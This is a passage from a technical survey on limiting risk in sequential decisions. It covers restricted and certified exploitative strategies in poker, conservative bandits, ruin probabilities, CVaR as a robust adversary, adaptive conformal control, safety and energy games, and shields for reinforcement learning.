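The agent can limit the risk more efficiently by allowing for errors in its model when it computes the response. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) do this by solving a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may play freely otherwise. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game, called a restricted response, ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

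In rock-paper-scissors, if the model predicts that the opponent always plays scissors, there are three possible responses (leaving aside ties at p = 1/3 and p = 2/3):

| Probability p | Restricted response | Payoff if the model is right | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| above 2/3 | always rock | 1 | −1 |

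The restricted response in the middle row is much better than a mix of the other two strategies. An agent that plays rock with probability 1/3 and otherwise picks a move at random has the same worst case of −0.33, but earns only 0.33 if the model is right. The restricted response does better because it never plays paper, which loses to scissors, and still sometimes plays scissors, which protects against an opponent who switches to paper.

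Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Safe Equilibrium* that a restricted response is the best response among the ε-safe strategies for some ε. But the same p can give a safe strategy against one model and a dangerous one against another, so p alone doesn't limit losses and the agent still has to measure ε.

### Certifying each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July, do this measurement before the agent uses a strategy. Their main test game is Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent starts with an approximate equilibrium strategy and sets a limit on exploitability, here 0.15 chips per hand, where each player's initial stake is 1 chip. In a match of 800 hands it stops at six checkpoints and does the following:

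1. It groups similar situations and compares how often the opponent has taken each action with the equilibrium frequency. It counts a deviation only when a confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points away from that frequency. The chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5 per cent, provided the opponent doesn't change its strategy.
2. It builds a model from the smallest deviations that the intervals allow.
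3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. For each candidate, it searches the whole game for the opponent's best reply and so finds the candidate's exploitability, which serves as its certificate. It plays a candidate only if the certificate is within the limit.

The last step doesn't use the model, so a bad model can lead the agent to an unprofitable strategy but not to one that loses more than 0.15 chips per hand in expectation, apart from a small numerical error. This holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy and changes its own in every hand. However, the limit applies to each hand separately, and unlike with gifts, the agent doesn't have to earn the amount it risks. Over 800 hands, the guarantee would permit an expected loss of 120 chips.

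Li and Huang tested the method on 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, such as folding the best possible hand, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. The comparison methods included an all-or-nothing rule, under which the player tests a suspected weakness in a tenth of the hands and switches to a full best response once the winnings confirm it. Gains are in chips per hand above the equilibrium payoff, averaged over the last fifth of the match.

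| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Mixture of best response and equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified restricted response | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | not certified |

The certified method gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, under which the agent often kept giving up payoff to run tests without ever reaching a decision. The mixture used the same model and gained slightly more than the certified method, but its exploitability was 13.6 times the limit. Most of the improvement comes from the restricted responses, since a fixed p of 0.5 did nearly as well. That value happened to stay within the limit, but in a smaller comparison p = 0.7 exceeded it by 65 per cent, and the certificate prevents the agent from playing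 such a strategy.

Li and Huang also ran the method against opponents designed to punish it, for 12,000 hands in each of three games: Leduc hold'em, a larger version of Leduc, and the bidding game Liar's Dice. The expected loss stayed within the certificate throughout, up to a numerical tolerance of 0.005. In Leduc, one opponent posed as a weak player and then switched to the best reply. It won 0.009 chips per hand from the certified agent, and 1.25 from an agent with the same model but no limit. These runs mainly check the software, because the guarantee already follows from the definition of exploitability.

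The method captured only 18 per cent of the gain available from a perfect best response, largely because small deviations take a long time to confirm. Of the 12 opponents with many slight deviations, the agent found enough evidence to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger Leduc game, it gained nothing from three opponents whose mistakes were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand, because the situations where they made those mistakes came up too rarely. The certificate requires searching the whole game, which takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc but is impossible in full-size poker.

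### Gathering information without giving up the floor

Some of the opponent's mistakes stay hidden however long the agent plays, because a player who folds doesn't show any cards. Suppose the opponent, when facing a bet, folds 70 per cent of its weak hands and 10 per cent of its strong ones. The agent sees only the hands that called, so an estimate from those hands puts both folding rates at zero. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that seeing more of these hands doesn't remove the error. An opponent can even fold too many strong hands and too few weak ones while its overall folding rate looks normal.

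In Guo's solution, the agent sometimes plays on until the cards are shown, unless the opponent folds. It can then estimate by subtraction how many weak hands the opponent folded. If the opponent must have held a weak hand in about 500 of 1,000 such situations, and the agent saw 150 weak hands, the opponent folded about 350.

Continuing to play this way can lose payoff, so every probe must keep a payoff floor, set below the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy by a stated amount, the permitted loss. The floor limits how often the agent can reach the situation it wants to observe. Guo defines the safe observation capacity as the highest achievable frequency, counting only the agent's choices and the deal of the cards. Under the paper's stated conditions, the number of hands needed is inversely proportional to this capacity and to the square of the allowed error, so halving the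 error takes four times as many hands. If the starting strategy never reaches the situation, the capacity is proportional to the permitted loss when that loss is small, so halving the permitted loss doubles the number of hands.

In a simplified version of the last two betting rounds of hold'em, Guo tested an opponent who folded too often in the final round. The initial stake was 1 chip, and the floor was 0.5 chips per hand below the starting guarantee. After a million hands, an agent that used only public actions could certify a gain of 0.485 chips per hand against this opponent. A second agent, which spent 80 per cent of its million hands on probes, could certify 0.692. The second agent's true gain was 0.810, close to the 0.828 it could have earned within the floor with full knowledge of the opponent. With a floor only 0.1 below the starting guarantee, the certified gains were 0.174 for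 the first agent and 0.271 for the second.

In a separate test, the opponent's public actions looked exactly like equilibrium play, so public data never revealed a way to exploit it. Probing detected the deviation in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms in 30 runs against an equilibrium player. These gains depend on the opponent keeping the same strategy, but the payoff floor holds against every possible opponent in every hand, including the hands used for probing.

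### Conservative bandits

The same idea works without an opponent if the agent has a default action whose reward it knows. A company may, for instance, want to try new web page designs without losing much of the revenue that its present design brings in. Wu, Shariff, Lattimore and Szepesvári introduced this problem in 2016 under the name conservative bandits. Let the default action earn μ₀ per round, and let α be the share of this reward that the agent may sacrifice. After every round t, the agent must satisfy

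total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t

Before trying an action other than the default, the agent assumes a pessimistic reward for it. If the total would still meet the floor, the agent tries the action. Otherwise, it takes the default. The agent can use the lower end of a confidence interval as the pessimistic value when rewards are random, but it has to assume zero when an adversary sets them.

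With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the floor rises by 0.45 per round, and each round with the default action adds 0.05 to the agent's reserve. A trial that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so the agent must take the default nine times before its first trial. If the trial goes well, the reserve grows and the next trial can come sooner. The reserve works like the balance of gifts, except that the agent can build it from the default action's known reward.

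The floor adds an amount to the regret that doesn't grow with the horizon. For random rewards and K actions, the total regret is of order √(KT) + K/(αμ₀), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. For adversarial rewards, the algorithm that Wu and colleagues analysed has a larger second term, K/(αμ₀)². With K = 10 and the numbers above, the second term is 200 units for random rewards and 4,000 for adversarial rewards, before constants and logarithms.

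The larger term comes from the early rounds. After t rounds, a learning algorithm for adversarial rewards may have earned about √(Kt) less than the default action would have, while the floor allows a shortfall of only αμ₀t. The allowed shortfall becomes as large as √(Kt) only after about K/(αμ₀)² rounds. Until then, the agent may have to play the default, losing up to 1 unit of reward each time. With random rewards, if the default is much worse than the best action, the agent soon learns this and can build its reserve with the better action.

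### A floor in expectation can still mean going broke

The conservative rule with a pessimistic reward of zero protects the agent's actual total in every run, whereas the floors in games protect only its expected payoff, so a player with limited money may still go broke. If an agent with 10 units plays matching pennies for 1 unit per game against an opponent with 990, choosing its moves by flipping a fair coin, and they play until one side runs out, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of going broke.

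Sørensen (2012), in *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, studies games that two players repeat until one of them has all the money. The goal is then to maximise the chance of being that player, which can require a different strategy from maximising the expected payoff of each game. Suppose the agent wins each game with probability p and may choose to double all stakes. With s = (1 − p)/p, starting money c and total money C, its chance of winning everything at the original stakes is

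(sᶜ − 1) / (s^C − 1)

Doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving both sides' money. If each side starts with 10 units and the agent wins 49 per cent of the games, its chance of winning everything is 40 per cent at the original stakes and 45 per cent at double stakes. If it wins 51 per cent of the games, the chances are 60 and 55 per cent. To maximise its chance of winning everything, the agent should therefore double the stakes when the odds are against it and keep them low when the odds favour it. This is the opposite of what maximises its expected payoff per game.

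Sørensen also constructed games in which the maximin strategy is disastrous. In one of them, the maximin strategy loses 0.001 units per game on average, which is the best floor available, but it can never win a unit, so the agent is certain to run out of units eventually. Another strategy loses 0.002 units per game on average but wins a unit in 49.9 per cent of the games and loses one in the rest. If the agent starts with 99 units and the opponent with 1, this strategy has about a 99 per cent chance of winning everything.

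The best strategy generally depends on how much money each side has left, and computing it may take too long. Sørensen's simpler method uses one strategy throughout. It replaces every payoff a with

(sᵃ − 1) / ln s

and searches for the value of s at which the transformed game has a maximin value of 0. The agent then plays the maximin strategy of that game. If s is above 1, the transformation gives large wins extra weight, so an agent at a disadvantage takes more risk. If s is below 1, large losses count for more and the agent becomes more cautious. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which the player who acts first loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average, s is about 1.062. That player should bluff with the worst card 37.6 per cent of the time instead of 33.3 per cent. When all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1, the method gives the highest winning probability that any strategy can guarantee.

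An agent that keeps playing against an opponent with unlimited money will eventually go broke unless its expected payoff is positive or it can avoid losing altogether. If its expected payoff is positive and each game pays 1 or −1, the probability that it ever goes broke is sᶜ, where s is its probability of losing a game divided by its probability of winning one, and c is the number of units it starts with. An agent that wins 51 per cent of its games has a 67 per cent chance of going broke if it starts with 10 units, and about a 2 per cent chance if it starts with 100.

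## Limiting risk without knowing the odds

A risk limit caps the chance of ruin, which a floor on expected payoff doesn't do, but the limit is stated in terms of probabilities that the agent may not know. An agent with rough estimates of the odds can protect itself against estimation errors up to a fixed size. An agent with no estimates can still control how often it makes mistakes by becoming more cautious after each one and less cautious otherwise.

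### Tail risk as an adversary with limited power

Suppose a firm's model predicts a loss of 0 with probability 90 per cent, 10 with probability 8 per cent and 100 with probability 2 per cent. The mean loss is 2.8. The worst 5 per cent of cases consist of the 2 per cent in which the firm loses 100 and another 3 per cent in which it loses 10, so the conditional value at risk (the average loss in those cases) is

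(2 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 46

Now suppose that the model is wrong and an adversary picks the true probabilities. It may multiply each of the model's probabilities by any factor up to 20, provided the results add up to 1. To do the most damage, it raises the chance of losing 100 from 2 to 40 per cent. It puts the remaining 60 per cent on the loss of 10, which takes a factor of only 7.5. The expected loss is then

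0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46

The two figures always agree. A factor of 20 lets the adversary concentrate all the probability on any 5 per cent of cases, and the worst 5 per cent do the most damage. For a finite list of outcomes, *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes the adversary's options as all probabilities qᵢ with

qᵢ ≤ pᵢ / κ

where pᵢ is the model's probability and κ is the tail share, here 0.05. A smaller tail share means a stronger adversary:

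| Worst share of cases | Largest factor | Average loss in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 20 | 46 |
| 2% | 50 | 100 |

If a firm keeps its average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases at 46, its expected loss is therefore at most 46 under any probabilities within a factor of 20 of its model's. For instance, if the true probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 per cent, the expected loss is 12.

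The adversary can't create outcomes that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero. If the firm has overlooked a loss of 1,000 that occurs 5 per cent of the time, its expected loss is at least 50. The adversary also can't make a loss larger. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers an adversary who can also move the outcomes. If the average movement is at most r and the loss is the outcome itself, the worst case rises by r/κ, where κ is the tail share. With r = 0.5 and κ = 5 per cent, that adds 10 units, since the adversary leaves 95 per cent of cases alone and makes each of the others 10 units worse.

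### Spreading the adversary's power over time

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends the equivalence to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about its total loss. The adversary may multiply the probabilities by different factors at every step, but the product of these factors along any sequence of events must stay within the cap, so in the paper's words "the worst cannot happen at each time".

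Suppose a carrier makes two trips, each with a 10 per cent chance of losing cargo worth 100. It has a 1 per cent chance of losing both cargoes and an 18 per cent chance of losing exactly one, so its average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases is (1 × 200 + 4 × 100) / 5 = 120. To make both losses certain, the adversary would have to multiply their joint probability by 10 × 10 = 100, but its cap is 20. One of its best plans is to raise the chance of the first loss to 60 per cent, a factor of 6. If the carrier loses the first cargo, the adversary has a factor of 20/6 left, which raises the chance of the second loss to a third. If the first cargo arrives, the adversary makes the second loss certain. The expected total loss is again 120.

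If the cap of 20 applied to each trip separately, the adversary could make both losses certain, for a total of 200. An agent that applies conditional value at risk at every stage plans against this stronger adversary. *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs* (2025) calls this alternative a dynamic risk measure. Chow and colleagues consider it very conservative.

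Planning for the total is harder because the relevant tail share changes along the way. After losing the first cargo, the carrier should look at the worst 30 per cent of what may follow (6 × 5 per cent), but after a safe arrival only at the worst 2.2 per cent. Chow and colleagues therefore designed a planning algorithm that tracks the current tail share along with the state. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that this algorithm can overestimate the tail return by any amount. In one example, it estimates a tail return of 100 for actions whose true tail return is 0. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a case in which no single policy based on the current tail share is optimal for every starting share. Both results concern the search for a policy, and for any given policy the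 tail average still equals the worst case the adversary can cause.

### Controlling how often errors occur

An agent without even rough odds can use conformal prediction, which turns a forecast into a range, such as a price between 0.8 and 1.2, and counts an error when the true value falls outside it. The standard version makes the range wide enough to have contained the true value in, for example, 90 per cent of past cases. This works if new cases are exchangeable with past ones, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. A seller who reacts to the agent's forecasts breaks that assumption.

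Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the assumption by adjusting the range after every round. Let α be the target error rate, αₜ the rate the forecaster aims for in round t, and errₜ 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With step size η, the update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

For a target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, an error lowers αₜ by 0.045, which widens the next range, and a correct range raises it by 0.005. If αₜ falls below 0, the forecaster gives a range that includes every possible value, so an error is impossible and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the range is empty, so an error is certain and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore always stays between −η and 1 + η.

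Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

α_(T+1) = α₁ + η(αT − number of errors)

which rearranges to

(number of errors) / T − α = (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / (ηT)

The right-hand side is at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT) in size. With α₁ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, that is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the error rate is within 1.9 percentage points of 10 per cent. The bound on excess errors is tighter. Since α_(T+1) is at least −0.05, errors can exceed the target of 100 by at most 0.15/0.05 = 3. The argument uses no probabilities, so the bound holds in every run, even against an adversary who sees each range before choosing the price.

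Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. A forecaster that kept αₜ fixed missed far too often on some of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90 per cent correct over two-year windows. They used a step size of 0.005 to keep the ranges steady. With a step this small, the bound on the gap between the error rate and the target over 1,000 rounds is 18 percentage points, but the error rate can exceed the target by at most 2.1 points.

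### From predictions to actions

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update directly to actions. A single number λ ranks the agent's options from cautious to aggressive, like the speed of a conveyor belt from which a robot picks items. After each round the agent observes its loss ℓₜ, between 0 and 1, and sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ)

where ε is the target for the average loss. The belt speeds up after a loss below the target and slows down after a loss above it.

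The agent also needs a counterpart to the range that includes everything. There must be a setting λₛ such that, if λ stays at or below it for K rounds, the average loss over those rounds is at most ε whatever happens. The K rounds allow for a robot that can't change course at once. Adding up the updates as before gives, after t rounds (with t at least K),

average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λₛ)/η + K) / t

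With λ₁ = 0.5, λₛ = 0, η = 0.05 and K = 5, the excess is at most 15/t, or 0.015 after 1,000 rounds. The bound doesn't depend on how good the agent's predictions are.

In simulations of the conveyor belt with a target of 5 per cent failed grasps, the method kept to the target on average, while two standard bandit algorithms exceeded it. Lekeufack and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a busy area among recorded pedestrians, with the aim of keeping its average distance to the nearest person at 2 metres or more:

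| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| Always very cautious | never arrives | 2.27 m | no |
| Adaptive ranges for pedestrians' positions, step size 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | no |

The controller with the smaller step size kept an average distance of 3.3 metres, well above the target, but still hit someone. The comparison covers only one scene, but it shows that a limit on an average may do little to prevent a single accident.

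The method doesn't guarantee any reward. In simulated stock trading with a 25 per cent limit on annual losses, the agent kept to the limit even when its forecasts were worse than having none. But it lost the full amount allowed, because it takes more risk whenever its losses are below the target. *Safety-Aware Algorithms for Adversarial Contextual Bandit* (Sun, Dey and Kapoor, 2017) guarantees both a risk limit and low regret against an adversary, provided some mixture of the available policies meets the risk limit in every round. Its bound on the excess risk shrinks much more slowly than the bound for the controller in the example above. After a million rounds it is about 0.03 per round, ignoring constants, compared with 0.000015 for the controller.

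### When no option is fully safe

Unlike a forecaster, who can always avoid error by giving a uselessly wide range that includes every value, an agent may have no action that is sure to be safe. In the pedestrian simulations, for example, people sometimes walked into a robot that had stopped. If losses stay above the target even at the most cautious setting, λ keeps falling and the bound no longer applies.

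Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, studied a fallback that is itself learned. Their agent follows its ordinary policy until the estimated safety of the next action, minus a margin, falls below a threshold. It then switches to the safest policy it has learned. Adaptive conformal inference sets the margin from recent errors in the safety estimates. In a simulated driving task of 1,000 steps, the averages were:

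| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 287.2 | 0 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive margin, 50% target error rate | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive margin, 10% target error rate | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Most of the lost performance comes from using a fallback at all. The adaptive margin removes most of the remaining unsafe steps and reduces performance only slightly more. A step counts as unsafe when the learned safety estimate is negative, so both the guarantee and these counts depend on that estimate. Huriot and colleagues don't certify that the fallback avoids collisions.

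### Errors that come in clusters

A limit on the long-run error rate allows many errors in a row. For the forecaster with a 10 per cent target and a step size of 0.05, 180 correct ranges raise αₜ from 0.1 to 1 and shrink the range to almost nothing. An adversary can then cause 23 errors in a row before the range includes everything again. The error rate over these 203 rounds is 11.3 per cent, which is within the bound. With a step size of 0.005, the adversary can cause more than 200 errors in a row. A patient attacker could therefore behave predictably for a long time and then strike repeatedly.

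Larger steps shorten the clusters of errors. Under the conditions in *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025), at least nine correct ranges follow every error if the target error rate is 10 per cent. But on an arbitrary sequence, only a range that includes every possible value is certain to be correct, so the forecaster has to give that range for nine rounds after each error.

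Strict control of the error count also has a drawback when the data are random and nobody is attacking. An ideal forecaster who knows the distribution, and has exactly a 10 per cent chance of error in each round, makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 30. A forecaster whose count must stay within a few errors of 1,000 therefore has to keep departing from the ideal ranges. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that there is a sharp threshold in how strict the control can be. If the error rate over T rounds only has to come within order 1/√T of the target, the forecaster disagrees with the ideal one in order √T rounds, the same order as without the requirement. If it has to come within order 1/T, as with a constant step size, they disagree in a constant share of all rounds. Gui and colleagues achieve the best possible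 order by using ordinary conformal ranges and overriding them only when the error count is about to leave the permitted band.

Errors can also cluster in one kind of case. If a tenth of an agent's customers are new, the agent can meet a 10 per cent error target while being wrong about every new customer and right about all the others. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that meets the target within each of several possibly overlapping groups that the user chooses in advance. The method also works on adversarial data.

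### Errors of different sizes

An error rate of 10 per cent allows 100 errors in 1,000 rounds, however severe each one is. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) replaces the count of errors with a loss that also reflects their cost. If costs are bounded, the long-run average cost per round is at most the target α divided by a sensitivity parameter that the user chooses. With α = 0.1 and a parameter of 2, the limit is 0.05 units per round, which still permits one error with a cost of 50 units in every 1,000 rounds.

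Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, limit the tail average itself on any sequence of losses. The agent keeps a running estimate νₜ of where the worst cases begin and gives each round a score:

νₜ + max(ℓₜ − νₜ, 0) / κ

It then updates λ as in conformal decision theory, with this score in place of the loss. Suppose κ is 0.15, νₜ is 0.1 and the target is 0.1. A loss of 0.05 scores 0.1 and leaves λ unchanged. A loss of 0.4 scores 2.1, so with a step size of 0.05 it lowers λ by 0.1. An online learning algorithm adjusts νₜ. For the best fixed ν in hindsight, the average score equals the tail average of the actual losses. Because the algorithm has low regret, keeping the average score at the target also keeps the tail average close to the target.

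After T rounds, the tail average exceeds the target by at most an amount of order 1/√T, whereas the excess for an ordinary average is of order 1/T. For losses between 0 and 1 and a tail made up of the worst 15 per cent of rounds, the main term of the proven bound is about 15/√T. After 10,000 rounds, this term is still about 0.15, which is more than the target of 0.1.

Their experiments went better than this bound suggests. In one, a filter blocked responses from a small language model, Llama 3.2-3B, when their predicted toxicity exceeded λ. The target was an average toxicity of 0.1 in the worst 15 per cent of rounds. A second scoring model was used in place of human judges. This average stayed close to the target even as the experimenters made toxic responses more frequent. With a fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, the average stayed well below the target, so the filter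 blocked more responses than necessary.

In the other experiment, the method divided money between US shares and Treasury bonds from 1991 to 2025, with a target average loss of 1 per cent on the worst 15 per cent of days. Measured over 180-day windows, this average stayed near the target, though it rose modestly in the 2008 crisis and after 2020. The theorem assumes that the most cautious setting gives the smallest possible loss. That holds in the toxicity test, where the most cautious setting blocks every response, but a portfolio of Treasury bonds can still lose money, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the portfolio experiment.

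### Guarantees for the next decision

None of these long-run limits bounds the risk of the agent's next action. Methods that do so need data resembling the situation the agent will face. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, gives each proposed action a risk score and lets the agent carry it out only if the score is low enough. It calibrates the threshold on n actions known to be harmful or harmless, choosing the highest one for which

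(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 499 test actions and α = 1 per cent, the threshold may let through at most four harmful ones. With fewer than 99 test actions, even a threshold that lets through no harmful ones fails the test. A threshold that passes keeps the expected rate of harmful actions at or below 1 per cent, provided new actions are exchangeable with the test actions. An attacker who designs a screen to mislead the agent breaks this condition.

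An agent also changes its own data when it learns a new policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses data from a policy known to be safe to decide which actions a new policy may take and how often, so that its expected loss stays within the limit. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) extends this to agents that repeatedly learn and deploy new policies. Its method deploys only policies whose upper confidence bound on risk is below the limit, so the limit holds with high probability instead of only on average. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it may not hold when data are scarce.

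## Checking every action against what could follow

An agent can also judge its next action without relying on past data, by working out everything that could happen afterwards. It needs to know which moves its adversary could make, but not how likely each one is.

Suppose an agent must never let its balance fall below zero, and another party offers it a job that costs 6 units now. The other party then either returns 8 units, or demands 3 more before returning 10. The agent can't back out once it has started. The job makes a profit of 2 units without the extra demand and 1 unit with it. A check that only compared the initial price with the balance would allow an agent with 7 units to take the job, but the extra demand could then push its balance below zero. The job is safe only with a balance of at least 9.

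The stopping rule for budgets, which compares the remaining money with the highest possible price, avoids this problem because every purchase ends within its round and the agent can decline all later offers. The agent has to look further ahead when an action commits it to more than one round.

### Safety games

A safety game describes such a problem as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action and the adversary picks a reply, and together these determine the next state. Some states violate the limit, and the agent wins if the game never enters one. The agent can find the states from which it can win by elimination:

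1. Start with the set W of all states that don't violate the limit.
2. Remove each state in which, whatever action the agent takes, the adversary has a reply that leads out of W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In symbols, each pass replaces W with

{ s in W : for some action a, next(s, a, y) is in W for every reply y }

The remaining states are called the winning region. In each of them, the agent has an action that keeps it inside the region however the adversary replies, so it can stay there forever. From any state outside the region, the adversary can force a violation whatever the agent does.

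*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that has to slow down long before it reaches a cliff. Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 square per step. On the last square before the drop, a car with a speed of 2 goes over even if it brakes, because it still moves 1 square. The first pass removes this state. If the car has a speed of 3 and two squares ahead of it before the drop, braking takes it to the last square at a speed of 2, so the second pass removes that state too. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) classifies losing states by the number of steps within which the opponent can force a violation, and each pass of the elimination covers one more step.

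The elimination is fast for a given list of states. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives a version in which the two sides move in turn. The algorithm counts the moves that still lead to W from each state where the agent moves, and removes the state when its count reaches zero. It removes a state where the adversary moves as soon as one move from it leads out of W. The algorithm looks at each move only once, so its running time is proportional to the number of moves.

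Random policies are essential for payoff floors, but they don't help with a hard limit, because a single unsafe draw can break it.

### Energy games and the least starting credit

Extra money never makes a safe action unsafe, so an agent with a running balance only has to know the least balance that is enough at each stage. It doesn't have to treat each combination of stage and balance as a separate state, which would make about a million states with 100 stages and balances of up to 10,000 units. Researchers call this kind of problem an energy game. *Symbolic BDD and ADD Algorithms for Energy Games* (2016) distinguishes the question of whether any finite starting credit is enough from the question of what the least such credit is.

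Let e(s) be the least credit at stage s, and let w be the change in the balance that a move brings, which is negative for a payment. A move to stage s′ then requires a credit of

max(0, e(s′) − w)

If the agent moves at stage s, e(s) is the smallest of these requirements, because the agent can choose the cheapest move. If the other party moves, e(s) is the largest. The calculation starts with zero at every stage and applies the rule until nothing changes. For an agent that has decided to take the large job, it gives:

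| Pass | Credit needed before paying 6 | Credit needed after paying 6 | Credit needed after paying the extra 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

*Fast Algorithms for Energy Games in Special Cases* (2023) proves that i passes of the calculation give exactly the credit an agent needs to play for i rounds. Checking only the price is therefore the same as stopping the calculation after one pass, when the result is still 6.

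An agent with 7 units can work its way up to the large job if it can also take small jobs that cost 2 and always return 3, since two of them raise its balance to 9. If there are no small jobs, it has to decline the large one every time and earns nothing, even if the other party would make the extra demand only once in a thousand jobs. This is because the check ignores probabilities, unlike a limit on expected cost.

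Sometimes no amount of credit is enough, for example when the other party can repeat its demand for 3 units as often as it likes. The credit needed after paying 6 then rises to 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on. To detect such cases, *Featured Games* (2020) adds up the largest single payment at each stage, which here gives 6 + 3 = 9. If the credit needed exceeds this total, the adversary can lead the agent round a loop that loses money every time.

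The calculation takes longer when the amounts are large. *An Improved Pseudo-Polynomial Upper Bound for the Value Problem* (2015) cites a running-time bound for the standard algorithm that is proportional to the product of the number of stages, the number of moves and the largest amount. Counting in hundredths of a unit instead of whole units therefore multiplies the bound by 100.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* applies a similar rule to damage that the agent can never repair. Each transition causes 0 or 1 units of damage, and the least damage allowance for taking action a in state s is

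k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { damage + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) }

Here chance takes the place of the adversary. The calculation has to start at zero to find the least solution of the equations, because adding 1 to every allowance gives another, larger solution.

The rule depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so an agent can learn it from relatively little data. Suppose there are 100 states and 10 actions, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 1 per cent. About 1,700 samples of each action in each state are enough to find all the transitions with 99 per cent confidence. This works for a random environment, but an adversary could hold back a move until the agent has finished sampling.

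### Shields

Alshiekh and colleagues used the winning region to build a shield, a component outside the learned policy that blocks unsafe actions. They computed the shield in advance from a precise statement of the limit and a model of the environment. The model may be coarse, but it has to include everything the environment could do.

During operation, the shield receives a summary of the current state. If it is placed before the agent, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. If it is placed after the agent, it either passes on the agent's chosen action or replaces it with a safe one. In both positions it intervenes only when an action could lead out of the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that every such intervention is necessary, because for each blocked action, some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far could cause a violation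 whatever the agent did next.

A shield placed after the agent also works with a policy that has finished training. If the agent is still learning, it needs a rule for scoring an action the shield has replaced. It can penalize the action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. Under either rule, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay after training.

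One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. After each change, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close again. A check that looked only one second ahead would still allow opening at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow within two seconds.

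In an early experiment, Alshiekh and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so a right-angle turn took at least 12 steps. The shield's only input was which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away, and the shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, a shield prevented all violations without changing the agent's performance.

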